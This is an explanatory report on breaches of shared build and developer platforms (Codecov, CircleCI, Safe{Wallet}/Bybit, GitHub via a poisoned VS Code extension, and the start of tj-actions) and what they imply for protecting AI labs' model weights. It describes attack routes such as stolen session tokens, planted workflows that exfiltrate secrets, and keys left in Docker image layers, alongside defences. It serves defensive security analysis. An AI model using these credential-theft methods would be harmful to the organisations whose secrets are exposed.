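# Breaches of shared build and developer platforms, from Codecov to tj-actions, and what they mean for AI labs' model weights

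## What does a build service hold, and why does one breach reach so many?

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is the automatic building, testing and release of software whenever its code changes. Many companies use a build service, a platform that runs CI/CD jobs for many customers. CircleCI and GitHub Actions are two of the best known. A build service needs some of its customers' passwords and keys to do its work, so attackers repeatedly target these platforms and the small components that run on them. In 2021, an altered script from Codecov, a company that measures how much of a program its tests cover, collected credentials for two months. In December 2022, an intruder stole CircleCI customers' secrets through one engineer's laptop, and the company disclosed the theft the following month. In 2025, someone tampered with tj-actions/changed-files, a free component that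 thousands of GitHub projects ran in their builds. Each breach affected downstream organisations, meaning the customers and users of the breached service or component, most of which had made no mistake other than relying on it.

Companies that train AI models write and ship software much as other companies do, but their most valuable property is a set of files called the model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they are enough to run it. Whether an attacker could reach those files through a breached build service depends on which credentials pass through the service and when.

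### One code change, from laptop to production

Suppose a developer fixes a bug in a JavaScript library that her company publishes and also uses in its own web service. She is logged in to GitHub, which hosts the company's repository (the project's code and its past versions). After GitHub checked her password and second factor, it gave her browser a session token, a cookie or key that keeps her logged in. Anyone who copies that token while it is valid can use her account without passing either check.

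A developer sends code from the command line using an SSH key (a cryptographic key file) or a personal access token (PAT), a credential that lets its holder act as the user who created it, within set permissions. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two kinds. A classic token gives access to every repository its owner can access, including those of every organisation she belongs to, but she can restrict a fine-grained token to named repositories. She can set either kind to last indefinitely, unless her employer forbids it.

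Her change reaches the repository as a commit. Git, the version-control program underneath GitHub, gives each commit a SHA, a hash that identifies one exact version of the repository's code. Hashes are awkward for people to use, so they also attach tags, movable names such as v45 that point to one version. The difference between tags and SHAs contributed to much of the trouble in later years. GitHub's *Secure use* explains that an attacker who gains access to a repository can move a tag to new code, but would need a collision in the hash function to pass off new code under an old SHA.

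The commit sets off a workflow, the file in a repository that tells GitHub Actions what to run and when. A workflow contains one or more jobs, and each job is an ordered list of steps. A step either runs a command or calls an action, which is a reusable step often written by a third party. The sample workflow in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) is typical. It fetches the code, installs the packages the code needs, builds and tests the project, and passes a coverage report to an action from Codecov. GitHub issues each job a temporary credential named GITHUB_TOKEN, which gives access only to that workflow's repository and expires when the job ends. A build service outside GitHub, such as CircleCI, needs its own credential. One common type is an OAuth token, which lets one service act on a user's account at another.

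The job runs on a machine called the runner. GitHub's own runners are fresh virtual machines that it discards after use. A company can also supply its own, known as self-hosted runners, where hostile code may survive from one job to the next. The runner starts by downloading packages, in this case from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and it needs a registry token if any of them are private. Many npm packages include an install script, a command written by the package's author that runs during installation. For years npm ran these scripts automatically, on laptops and runners alike, so installing a package could run a stranger's code. npm version 12, announced in July 2026 in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), made the scripts opt-in.

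Once the tests pass, a release job publishes the library to npm, traditionally with a long-lived publishing token. Anyone who holds that token can issue a new version to every user of the library. The job may also sign the release with a signing key, or produce a provenance attestation, which is a signed statement of the source code and build process that produced the package. Signatures help users detect a package that somebody swapped after the build, but they help much less when hostile code ran inside the build, because the resulting package still has a valid signature.

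The last step is deployment, when a job puts the new version of the web service on the company's cloud servers. The job needs a credential that lets it change what runs there. This can be a stored cloud key, or the job can use OIDC federation, in which it proves its identity to the cloud provider and receives a short-lived credential. npm accepts the same kind of proof for publishing.

### Why code in a job can read the job's secrets

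In CI/CD, a secret is any credential given to a job, such as a cloud key, publishing token or signing key. Secrets are hard to avoid. NSA and CISA's *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023) notes that the build has to log in to other systems with no person present to type a password. The customer therefore stores the secrets with the build service in advance. GitHub allows up to 1,000 secrets for an organisation, plus 100 for each repository and 100 for each environment (a named target such as "production"), according to its *Secrets reference*.

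When a workflow starts, the service decrypts the secrets and makes them available to the run. GitHub calls a job "a single trust domain" in its bug bounty rules, meaning that any step that can run code can read the job's token, the secrets passed to that job and the files on the runner, and can influence every later step. GitHub does not accept reports of one step spying on another in the same job, because it considers this intended behaviour.

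A test suite is a program, and so are the build tool, the third-party action and the install script of a package six levels down in the list of dependencies. They all run with the same rights, so the runner cannot distinguish a line that uses the cloud key to deploy from a line that copies the key to someone else's server. Build services do replace secrets with a placeholder in their logs, but this masking only prevents accidental exposure. GitHub's *Compromised runners* says masking is not a true security boundary, since an attacker can print a secret in altered form or send it straight out over the network. GitLab, a rival platform, gives its users much the same warning. Running each job on a fresh virtual machine does not prevent the theft either, because it takes less than a second.

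A job does not automatically receive everything in the store. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow has to name a secret before Actions can read it. GitHub also withholds secrets when an outsider proposes a change from a fork (a personal copy of the repository), at least under the ordinary trigger for such proposals, and a customer can require a person's approval before a job gets an environment's secrets. Yet *Secure use* warns that one compromised action would have access to all the secrets configured on the repository. The two documents seem to differ because *Secrets* covers what the service hands to a job, while *Secure use* also allows for what hostile code can do next, such as tampering with files that a later job will process. Estimates of the damage from a breach can differ widely depending on which of the two they use.

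### Three routes to many victims

An attacker who wants the secrets of many companies can tamper with a component that runs inside their jobs. Workflows commonly call an action by its tag, and GitHub looks up what the tag points to each time the workflow runs. GitHub (2026) acknowledges in its security roadmap for Actions that a compromised dependency can therefore spread at once to every workflow that refers to it. The attacker doesn't have to break into each company, because the companies' own runners fetch the altered code and execute it with access to their secrets. The attacks on the Codecov script and tj-actions both worked this way, as does a poisoned npm package with an install script. The usual countermeasure is pinning, which means naming a dependency by its commit SHA or exact version, so that a moved tag or a new release does not change what runs. Publishers can help by issuing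 immutable releases, which are GitHub releases whose tag and files nobody can change after publication. The damage is limited because the attacker gets secrets only from jobs that call the component while the bad version is in place.

A breach of the vendor's own store of secrets, as happened at CircleCI, has no such limit. A build service has to give each job the real key, so it must be able to recover every secret it holds, whereas a website only has to check its users' passwords and can store them as one-way hashes. GitLab, for instance, encrypts the secrets in its database and needs a separate file to decrypt them. This protects against a thief who copies only the database, but an intruder who obtains both gets the secrets of every customer in it, including those of projects that have not run a job for years.

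In the remaining route, an attacker uses a stolen developer credential to plant a new job. This works because, as *Secure use* states, any user with write access to a repository has read access to all of its secrets. The settings page never displays them, but anyone who can add a workflow can write one that reads the secrets and sends them to the attacker. GitHub had no central control over this until June 2026, when it introduced one as an optional preview. GitHub (2026) explained that a workflow had always run from the file in the commit that triggered it, so an attacker with access to the repository could alter that file. The attack requires no software flaw, and the job looks like any other to the build service. One credential reaches only the repositories that its owner can write to, so an attacker needs many credentials, or one that belongs to somebody important. However, the secrets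 in a planted job often include more PATs and publishing tokens, which give access to further repositories.

In 2023, NSA and CISA described three threat scenarios that roughly match these routes, although their scenario for a compromised build environment is more about altering builds than stealing what the service stores. Real attacks mix the routes. The tj-actions compromise, for example, began with a stolen token and ended with a tampered component.

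### Counting what a breach took

Reports of these incidents tend to give one large number, which may count exposed, leaked or used secrets. Exposed secrets are those an attacker could have reached. Leaked secrets are those that investigators have shown left the system. Used secrets are those that someone has shown were used to gain access.

A hypothetical build service has 10,000 customers, each of which has stored 12 secrets with it, for a total of 120,000. An intruder gets into the database and can decrypt all of it, so all 120,000 secrets are exposed. The server logs show that he downloaded the records of 1,500 customers, so 18,000 secrets leaked. Over the following months, six customers find strange logins and trace them to nine secrets, the only ones known to have been used.

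Suppose instead that the attacker tampers with an action that 400 of the customers run during the six hours before someone notices, in jobs that each receive 3 of the customer's 12 secrets. This exposes 1,200 secrets, or 4,800 if we assume a compromised action can reach all 12. Police later seize the server that collected the stolen secrets and find 240 on it, and customers report misuse of three. Or suppose he buys the stolen tokens of 50 developers, each at a different customer, and tries to use each token to plant a job that names all 12 of that customer's secrets. The service blocks him after 30 of the jobs have run, and five of the secrets turn up in later break-ins.

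| Invented breach | Customers within reach | Exposed | Leaked | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's store of secrets | 10,000 | 120,000 | 18,000 | 9 |
| Tampered component | 400 | 1,200 | 240 | 3 |
| Planted jobs | 50 | 600 | 360 | 5 |

In the first row, the exposed count is more than 13,000 times the used count. A newspaper could report that the breach hit 120,000 credentials while the company reported nine, and both would be accurate. If the investigators have the scope right, the exposed count is an upper limit. The used count is a lower limit, because an attacker who logs in with a valid key looks much like the customer, and somebody has to check the logs of the service where the key was used to notice him. The leaked count depends on luck, since the second row would have no reliable figure if the server had not been seized.

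Customers cannot wait to learn which secrets the attacker used. When tj-actions was compromised, CISA told affected organisations to assume that any secret they found exposed was compromised, and to replace it immediately (*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files...*, 2025). The work of cleaning up therefore grows with the number of secrets exposed, while the harm depends on how many are used and, even more, on what each one opens. If one of the nine used secrets is the publishing token of a popular library, that library's users could outnumber the build service's 10,000 customers many times over.

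For a company that guards model weights, the number of secrets exposed matters less than whether any of them can read the storage where the weights sit or change the code on the machines that load them. A job that deploys a model server could plausibly hold either kind of credential. Revoking a stolen cloud key ends the access it gave, but anyone who has already copied the weights can go on running the model, given enough hardware. A single stolen secret, if used, could therefore cause a permanent loss, even in a breach that otherwise did no harm. But a company can arrange its systems so that no build job ever holds such a credential. An attacker who stole everything in the build service's store would then still have further barriers to cross before reaching the weights.

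## How did an altered Codecov script collect credentials for two months?

Many customers ran Codecov's script in jobs that held cloud keys and publishing tokens, so the script could read those credentials even though Codecov needed only coverage reports. From 31 January 2021, an unknown attacker repeatedly altered the script so that it also sent the credentials to an outside server. One customer noticed the change on 1 April, and Codecov informed the others on 15 April.

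### Why jobs downloaded the script every time

Codecov named the script the Bash Uploader, after Bash, the command interpreter that runs it. According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader* documentation, the script detected which build service it was running on, gathered the tests' coverage reports, and uploaded them. It worked with any programming language, so a company could use it for all its projects.

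Codecov's standard instructions gave customers a single command that downloaded the latest version of the script from Codecov's website and immediately ran it. This suited hosted runners, which keep nothing between jobs and have to download the script each time anyway. Customers also didn't have to keep up with a script to which Codecov was "always pushing updates", as Tom Hu wrote in *Validating the Bash Script on CI* (2021), a post on Codecov's blog. But whoever controlled the file on Codecov's server decided what code ran in every customer's next job.

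Codecov also packaged the script as a GitHub action, an orb (CircleCI's equivalent of an action) and a step for Bitrise, another build service. All three ran the same file. Older entries in Codecov's *Releases* describe the GitHub action "pulling the bash script" while the job ran, with up to ten attempts if the connection failed. A customer who had pinned the action by its commit SHA had therefore locked only the wrapper's code, and the script it fetched could still change.

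### A storage key inside a public image

Codecov published a Docker image, a package that contains a program and the files it needs, for customers who preferred to run Codecov on their own servers. Docker builds an image in layers, adding one for each instruction that changes files. Docker's *Storage drivers* describes a layer as only a set of differences from the layer before it. When an instruction deletes a file, the new layer records the deletion, so the running program can no longer access the file. The earlier layer still contains it, and anyone who downloads the image gets that layer too.

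An engineer's build instructions might copy in a key, use it to fetch data from private storage, and then delete it. The finished program no longer contains the key when it runs, but a stranger can unpack the layer from the first step and read it, just as an earlier commit still contains a password that somebody removed from the current code.

Codecov's image had a key in one of these intermediate layers. The company blamed an error in how it created the image, but did not say which instruction put the key there. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) identifies the key as an HMAC key, a shared secret for signing requests, belonging to a Google Cloud Storage service account (an account for a program). Codecov kept the Bash Uploader in that storage, and the key let its holder overwrite the script. The post-mortem does not explain why a key with that permission was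 used in building the self-hosted product.

Codecov thought it very unlikely that the attack affected customers who ran its self-hosted product, because their jobs would normally fetch the script from their own installation.

### What the altered script sent

The attacker changed the script where it was stored, so customers still downloaded it from Codecov's genuine web address. The only change was one added line, which sent the attacker's server the address of the repository being tested and the job's environment variables, the named values that the operating system passes to each program it starts. Build services commonly use these variables to give secrets to a job, so the attacker could collect keys without searching the disk or knowing what each customer had named them. The repository address would have shown whose keys they were and where to try them first.

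The line collected less than hostile code in a job can reach. It sent only the variables visible to the uploader, so it missed any secret that the job kept only in a file or passed only to another step.

According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the altered version was in place during 108 separate periods between 31 January and 1 April, an average of nearly two a day. The company did not publish how long these periods lasted or explain the gaps between them. The attacker may have restored the clean file to avoid notice, or Codecov's own frequent updates may have overwritten the altered one. Either way, two customers who ran builds equally often could have had quite different exposure to the altered script.

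Rapid7 (2021), a security company and one of the affected customers, traced the collecting servers through its regular scans of the internet. It found that the attacker had set up the first on about 1 February and made it redirect visitors to Codecov's own website, so an engineer who opened the unfamiliar address from a log would have landed on a familiar page. The redirect was gone by 22 February. Rapid7 presumed that the server's owner had noticed the changes and removed the redirect, which would mean that the attacker had been using somebody else's machine. On about 7 March the attacker set up a second server that more closely resembled Codecov's setup at Google. Rapid7 last saw that server on 1 April.

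### The customer who compared checksums

A checksum is a hash of a file's contents, so changing even one character changes the checksum. Codecov published checksums for the Bash Uploader on GitHub. On the morning of 1 April, a customer found that the SHA-256 checksum of its downloaded script differed from the published one and emailed Codecov.

The comparison worked because Codecov kept the script in Google Cloud Storage and its checksum in a GitHub repository. The attacker's key gave access to the storage but not the repository. If Codecov had kept both under the same key, the attacker could have replaced both and the customer would have seen a match. Rapid7 recommends that software suppliers separate the two so that an attacker has to break into two systems.

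Few customers could have made the comparison without extra work. The standard command ran the script as it downloaded, without saving a file to check. Until 7 May 2021, the instructions on GitHub showed this command and a link to a file of SHA-1 hashes, but didn't explain how to use the hashes. *Update readme with verification steps* (thomasrockhu, 2021) added that explanation. According to Hu's blog post, a customer had to replace the one-line command with a step that saved the script, read its version number, fetched the checksums for that version and checked the script against them, and then run the script in another step. Even Codecov's own GitHub action did not check the script before version 1.4.0.

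Codecov's checksum checks did not always work. In *trying to add a this checksum check to my shell script* (Pure.Krome, 2021), a programmer asked on 20 April for help with a command from the documentation, and Hu replied that the documentation was wrong. The same day, version 1.4.0 of Codecov's action raised a false alarm and stopped people's builds. The log in *Action failed* (Lightrun, 2021) shows that the script's checksum was correct, but the comparison failed because Codecov's published list also had an entry for a second file.

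Large projects skipped the check too. On 29 April, two weeks after the disclosure, the Python developer Victor Stinner pointed out in *Code coverage on the CI* (2021) that Python's own builds were still running the downloaded script without validating it. Skipping the check did not have to cause harm, though. Duo (2021) quoted an email to a Python mailing list in which the maintainer Alex Gaynor explained why his project had lost nothing. It ran Codecov in many test jobs, but none of them held secrets, and its release jobs did not use Codecov.

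### Two weeks between discovery and disclosure

Codecov restored the script on 1 April and revoked the stolen key, which ended the collection, but customers did not yet know they had keys to replace. The company said it spent the next two weeks working with forensic specialists and federal investigators to find out what had happened, so it could give customers accurate information. It emailed affected customers on 15 April, 74 days after the first alteration.

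That delay is hard to justify from the customers' side. Codecov's main advice on 15 April was to list the environment variables in every job that had run the script and replace any that were sensitive. Customers could have done this on 2 April without knowing how the attacker got in. But an early announcement might have prompted the attacker to use the stolen keys before customers replaced them, though Codecov did not give this as its reason.

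CISA's *Codecov Releases Security Update* repeated the advice to replace credentials and added that customers should revoke and reissue any certificates the breach might have affected. Codecov also warned people who kept a local copy of the script. A copy saved during one of the 108 windows would have kept sending secrets after Codecov cleaned the original, for as long as the attacker's server could receive them. Rapid7 recommends keeping local copies if someone compares each new version with the last, because a change on the supplier's server then has no immediate effect.

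### How well the repairs fit the cause

Revoking the storage key was the most urgent repair, because Codecov could not recall copies of its public Docker images that people had already downloaded. Codecov also rebuilt the images and removed the old ones from Docker Hub, the public site where it distributed them. The new images were either squashed, which merges the layers so that deleted files are no longer stored in the image, or multi-stage, where Docker does the intermediate work in a temporary image and copies only the finished files into the public one.

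This fixes the leak as Codecov described it, but would not catch a key that ends up in the final image's files or settings. Docker's *Build secrets* warns that secrets passed as build arguments or environment variables persist in the final image. It recommends secret mounts, which make a key available for one instruction without storing it in the image. Docker now automatically warns developers when build instructions appear to set a secret through a build argument or environment variable.

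Codecov also replaced its other production keys, which was difficult because it could not easily tell when each key had been created or where it was used. It built an internal tool to track the keys. Codecov did not say in its post-mortem whether it also limited what each key could do, although a read-only storage key would have been useless for this attack.

The intrusion lasted two months partly because nothing alerted Codecov when the script changed. The company later set up alerts for any change to it. If those alerts had existed from the start and someone had read them, the intrusion should have lasted only hours or days. But Codecov often changed the script, so staff would have had to tell an attacker's change from a colleague's.

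Codecov made the most useful repair for customers on 3 May, when it put a copy of the script inside its GitHub action, so that customers who pinned the action also pinned the script. In *Pull in bash script and bump to 1.5.0* (2021), thomasrockhu confirmed that this change was part of the response to the breach.

In June, *Introducing Codecov's New Uploader* (Hooten, 2021) presented a replacement for the script that the company had been developing since before the attack. Hooten argued that a compiled program is harder to tamper with than a script. This is true but would not have helped here, since someone who can overwrite the stored file can replace it with another program. It matters more that Codecov signed the list of checksums with a private key, because an attacker who controlled the download site could replace the program and the checksums but could not produce a valid signature.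 Rapid7 cautions that attackers have stolen signing keys from servers before. Checking the signature was also optional, and the simplest example in Hooten's post still downloaded the latest version and ran it without checking it.

The GitHub action now checks the uploader's signature by default. However, Codecov's instructions for version 7, released in June 2026, show that the action again downloads the latest uploader while the job runs, unless the customer specifies a version. Pinning the action alone therefore no longer determines which version of the uploader runs. The signature check would stop a thief who had only a storage key, but not someone who could publish a properly signed release.

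The check itself failed on 6 June 2026, when the public key that the action uses to verify signatures was missing from Keybase, the website that hosted it, and uploads failed widely. Pingoru's *Codecov uploaders (Action/Orb/Step) fail gpg verification* (2026) reproduces Codecov's explanation that it had moved the same key to a new account and updated the latest versions of its tools. Six days later nanasess (2026), a contributor to the online-shop project EC-CUBE, proposed in *ci* that the project avoid the problem by downloading the program from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to Codecov's instructions, this option bypasses integrity checking. A customer who left that change in place would have lost the protection that exposed the 2021 attack.

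### What Codecov could not establish

Codecov said it could not determine conclusively who carried out the attack. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, lists the attacker as unknown in its catalogue entry, *Compromise of Codecov Bash Uploader tool*. Wiz, a cloud security company, does too. Codecov referred to a federal investigation, but an FBI spokesperson would not confirm or deny one to Cybersecurity Dive.

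The number of victims is also missing. Gizmodo noted that Codecov's announcement didn't say how many customers were affected. Codecov claimed on its website that more than 29,000 organisations used its tools, according to the customer account *Codecov bash uploader security issue*, and some reports treated that figure as the size of the breach. But it includes organisations whose jobs ran only between the periods when the script was altered, checked the script first or held no secrets.

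Codecov has not published a total number of exposed secrets, and counting them would require the contents of every job that ran the altered script. By 29 April Codecov had obtained a set of stolen environment variables, which it described as redacted and "non-exhaustive", so the count of leaked secrets is also incomplete. It began showing affected customers the names of variables that might have leaked, and it had evidence of how the attacker might have used some of them. HashiCorp, Twilio and Rapid7 were among the customers that later reported being affected.

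Codecov also did not say when it first published the image that contained the key. It dated the first unauthorised use to 31 January 2021, but by then the key could already have been available for months to anyone who downloaded the image and unpacked its layers.

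## How did one engineer's laptop expose CircleCI customers' secrets?

An intruder infected one CircleCI engineer's laptop, copied a session token from it, and used it to directly access the databases where the company kept its customers' secrets. The Codecov attacker, by contrast, had to wait for customers' jobs to run an altered script. Attackers also started from infected developer machines when they altered the Safe{Wallet} cryptocurrency site in February 2025 and copied GitHub's internal repositories in May 2026.

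### Why a stolen session gets past the second factor

When an employee logs in to a website, the server checks her password and second factor once, creates a long random token, records that the token belongs to her, and sends it to her browser. The browser attaches the token to every later request, because each request arrives separately and nothing else in it shows that she has logged in. The server looks up the token to identify her, so she does not have to enter her password or second factor again until the session ends.

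Two-factor authentication therefore protects the login but not the session that follows. Malware running under the employee's account can often read the session token, since her own browser must be able to read it. A thief can then use the token in a browser on another computer to continue her session. The server might detect an unfamiliar network address, but that isn't proof of theft, because employees also travel and change networks.

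Single sign-on (SSO) lets an employee log in once to an identity service, which then confirms her identity to the company's other systems. At many companies, one SSO session can therefore give access to many systems. The CircleCI engineer had an SSO session.

### From the laptop to the customers' secrets

According to CircleCI's incident report (2023), malware infected the laptop on 16 December 2022. The company's antivirus software did not detect the malware, which stole the session cookie and let the intruder impersonate the engineer remotely. The intruder explored CircleCI's systems on 19 December and copied customers' data on 22 December. The company found no later unauthorised activity in production, the live systems that serve customers.

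The engineer's regular duties included generating access tokens for production systems, so the intruder could generate them too. These tokens gave access to some of CircleCI's databases and other stores, including ones that held customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. A copied session stops working when it expires, but a thief who can create new credentials may be able to keep using them afterwards, and can give them to a program that copies data in bulk. CircleCI did not publish how many tokens the intruder created or how long they lasted.

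CircleCI had encrypted all of this data in storage, but its running software needed the decryption keys to give jobs their secrets. The intruder extracted keys from a running process and took them along with the encrypted data. CircleCI said only that the intruder could have read the data, but it told customers to assume that this had happened.

A company can make this harder by keeping the keys in separate hardware that decrypts data on request but never releases the keys. An intruder who controlled the software could still request decryption, but only while connected, so they could not decrypt a stolen copy of the database later. The hardware could also limit and record the requests.

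CircleCI learned of the problem from a customer, who reported suspicious activity involving its own GitHub OAuth token on 29 December, a week after the theft. CircleCI confirmed the next day that someone had compromised the token, and on 31 December it began replacing all its customers' GitHub OAuth tokens. This took until 7 January, partly because GitHub limits the rate of such requests, though it raised the limit for CircleCI.

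By 4 January the company had worked out how the intruder got in. It cut off the engineer's access at 16:35 UTC, 19 days after the infection, and two hours later removed production access from nearly all employees. That evening it finished replacing every production machine the intruder might have touched. At 02:30 UTC on 5 January, it emailed customers and told them to replace every secret they had stored with CircleCI.

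Customers learned of the theft 13 days after it happened and six days after CircleCI received its first warning. Codecov had taken two weeks to tell its customers after its own first warning. CircleCI had begun replacing tokens before it understood the breach, but it could replace only credentials that it or a partner controlled. A customer's database password or npm publishing token stayed valid until the customer changed it.

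CircleCI published no count of the secrets or customers affected. It could not see whether anyone had used the stolen keys to access other companies' systems, and fewer than five customers had reported such access when it published its report.

### The Safe developer's workstation

Safe{Wallet} is a multi-signature wallet, so several people have to approve each cryptocurrency transfer. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange that used it. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a group with links to the North Korean state.

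heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* summarises the preliminary report by Safe, the company that runs the wallet. On 4 February the attackers compromised the Mac of a developer who was one of the few employees with elevated access. The malware apparently arrived in a Docker project that looked like a stock-investment simulator, and investigators suspected that the attackers had tricked the developer into downloading it. The attackers entered the developer's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), where Safe ran its website, the next day. They later deleted their malware and the laptop's command history, which left gaps in the investigation.

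Safe required its developers to repeat multi-factor authentication at AWS every 12 hours. According to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, the attackers tried and failed to register their own authentication device, which would have let them pass that check without the developer. They used the developer's active session tokens instead, so they had to work when the developer did. This also made them harder to notice, and the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* links their timing to the failure to detect them before the theft.

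Safe's website loaded its code from an Amazon storage bucket. Distrust's *The Safe{Wallet}/Bybit incident report and mitigation strategies* quotes a finding by Sygnia, a security company that investigated the theft, that the attackers had changed JavaScript files directly in that bucket. The date of 19 February for this change is better supported than the 17 February date given by heise online. The forensic finding quoted in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet* (Richardson, 2025) puts the change at 15:29 UTC on 19 February. *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction by the security company Elastic, cites an archived copy of the site from that day that contains the malicious code, and lists only the attackers' command traffic for 17 February.

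The new code targeted Bybit's wallet and left other customers' transfers alone. When Bybit's employees opened the site to approve a routine transfer, they saw the destination they expected, but the code gave them a different transaction to sign. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that Bybit required at least three signers, and all of them approved the substituted transaction. Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

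At this stage, the attack resembled Codecov's more than CircleCI's, because someone with write access to a company's storage had overwritten a file that customers trusted and ran. Safe already required several colleagues to review changes before they reached production. Asked on X how the attackers had avoided this, Safe's chief product officer, Rahul Rumalla, said only that they had cleverly got around the company's precautions. The reviews may have covered changes to the source code but not direct changes to the storage bucket. Outsiders cannot confirm this because, as Elastic notes, Safe has not disclosed the developer's permissions or its deployment process.

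### The GitHub employee's editor extension

On 18 May 2026, GitHub detected that attackers had compromised an employee's device through a poisoned extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a widely used code editor. In its *Investigation update* (2026), GitHub said it believed the attackers had copied only its internal repositories. They claimed to have taken about 3,800, which GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its investigation. GitHub had no evidence that they had reached customers' own repositories, but some of the internal ones held customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations.

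GitHub replaced its most important secrets that day and the next. On 26 May it announced that it was also replacing the signing key for GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines. Customers' servers use this key to check that an update comes from GitHub. GitHub called the replacement a precaution because of which repositories the attackers had taken, and said all the update files it hosted were valid. It did not report that the key had leaked. Every Enterprise Server customer still had to install the new public key before their servers could accept another update.

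GitHub's statement does not name the extension, but it was Nx Console. The Hacker News (2026) reported that GitHub had confirmed this, and Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* reported that Jeff Cross, the chief executive of Nx, had also confirmed it. Earlier, on 20 May, Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) quoted Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who had thought the recent poisoning of Nx Console was a separate incident.

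Nx makes build tools for developers, and attackers had already compromised its npm packages in 2025. *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) traces the new attack to 11 May, when an Nx contributor installed packages for an unrelated project. One was a malicious version from TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages that attackers had poisoned 77 minutes earlier. The project was set to block versions less than seven days old, but its package manager was too old to support the setting and silently ignored it. The TanStack campaign also reached two employee devices at OpenAI.

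The malware stole the contributor's token for GitHub's command-line tool and was using it within 74 seconds. The attackers planted a workflow designed to collect the organisation's secrets and deleted records of workflow runs. This left traces in the audit log, but nobody at Nx noticed. On 18 May the attackers published a poisoned version of Nx Console under the contributor's name.

The bad version of the extension was available on Microsoft's marketplace for about 18 minutes and on Open VSX, an alternative marketplace, for about 36. Hsu gives 11 minutes for Microsoft's marketplace, counting from when a maintainer received a routine email about the new version and realised that nobody had planned a release. That was long enough to reach users because VS Code can update extensions automatically. Microsoft counted 28 installations, but Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations. Activations normally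 outnumber installations, and Nx suspected that Microsoft's figure might leave out automatic updates.

An editor extension can read whatever the developer can. This one looked for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, cloud credentials, and the contents of the password manager 1Password if the developer had it unlocked. GitHub has not disclosed which credential the attackers used to copy its repositories, so we can't tell whether they stole a browser session, as the CircleCI attackers did.

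### Which step each defence would have stopped

The table gives the step that each defence could have prevented, as far as the companies' accounts allow a judgement.

| Defence | CircleCI | Safe | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device-bound session | Using the copied session on another computer | Using the copied AWS tokens on another computer, if the binding covered them | Unclear, because GitHub has not named the credential |
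| Short session | Later use of the first copied session | None: Safe already had a 12-hour limit | Probably none, because the theft was too quick |
| Repeated authentication for production access | Creating production tokens | Overwriting the website's files | Probably none, because reading code is routine work |
| Second person's approval | Creating production tokens | Overwriting the website's files | Publishing the poisoned extension, at Nx |

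A device-bound session ties the token to one computer. At login, the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one in the computer's security chip, which does not release it. The server then regularly checks that the browser still has the private key. A thief who copies the token to another machine fails the next check. This defense would have suited the CircleCI case well because the intruder worked from a remote location. The intruder could still have sent requests through the infected laptop, but only while the malware remained in place and the laptop was online.

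The attackers at Safe also used the developer's account from elsewhere. AWS recorded connections through a commercial VPN from a version of Linux made for security testing, while the developer used a Mac. But Safe has not explained how the developer obtained the tokens, and a protection built into the browser would not cover tokens issued to a command-line tool, like the one stolen from the Nx contributor. Nx now requires its developers to run GitHub's command-line tool through a password manager that supplies the credential for one command at a time. This keeps the token off the disk, but malware can still take it from a password manager that the developer has left unlocked.

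Shorter sessions help when a thief copies a token once and cannot return for another. CircleCI did not disclose how long its sessions lasted, but six days passed between the infection and the theft of data. A 12-hour limit would have ended the first copied session long before then. But the intruder could have stolen the next one as long as the malware remained on the laptop. The attackers at Safe kept their access for two weeks despite such a limit. At GitHub, the poisoned extension appeared at 12:30 UTC on 18 May, and the company reported containing the compromise the same day. The attackers therefore seem to have copied thousands of repositories in less than a day, and a session limit of several hours might not have interrupted them.

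Step-up authentication requires an employee who has already logged in to provide the second factor again before a sensitive action. CircleCI introduced it for the employees who kept production access, expecting it to help prevent unauthorised access even when someone steals a session. It would have stopped the intruder from creating production tokens, unless the intruder had waited for the engineer to pass the check and then used the resulting approval. A company can mostly prevent this by making each approval valid for a single action and requiring the employee to touch a physical security key, which malware cannot do.

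The attackers' failed attempt to register a new device at Safe is some evidence that such checks work. Elastic attributes the failure to AWS refusing that kind of change from a session without proof of multi-factor authentication. If Safe's storage bucket had required a fresh check before anyone overwrote the website's code, the attackers would probably have needed the developer's cooperation on 19 February. The same measure would work poorly in GitHub's case, because developers copy repositories all day and would soon approve every prompt without reading it. Limiting how many repositories one employee can read would have helped more, as would an alarm when one account copies hundreds of them.

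If an action needs a second person's approval, an attacker who fully controls one laptop still cannot complete it. Nx already required this approval for releases of its main packages, but any core contributor could publish the Nx Console extension alone. Nx now requires someone other than the person who started the extension's release to approve it, which would have stopped the attackers on 18 May if they held only one contributor's credentials. At CircleCI, a colleague might have questioned a request for production tokens that the engineer had not mentioned, but might also have approved it out of habit, since creating such tokens was part of the engineer's job.

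An approval can fail even when everyone follows the rule, as it did at Bybit, where all the signers relied on the same altered website. Adding a fourth or fifth signer would have made little difference. The signers needed to check the transaction on a system that the attackers did not control. Distrust, a security consultancy, proposes a similar separation for the website itself, where one engineer deploys new code and another independently verifies that the running code matches the source repository.

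## How did a stolen token lead to the tj-actions compromise?

The attackers who altered tj-actions/changed-files in March 2025 collected three personal access tokens, using each one to reach the next. The action lists the files that a change affects, so that a workflow can, for example, test only those. Its maintainer used a bot account to help run the project, and the attackers reached that account through two other free tools: SpotBugs, which looks for bugs in Java code, and reviewdog, which helps with code review.

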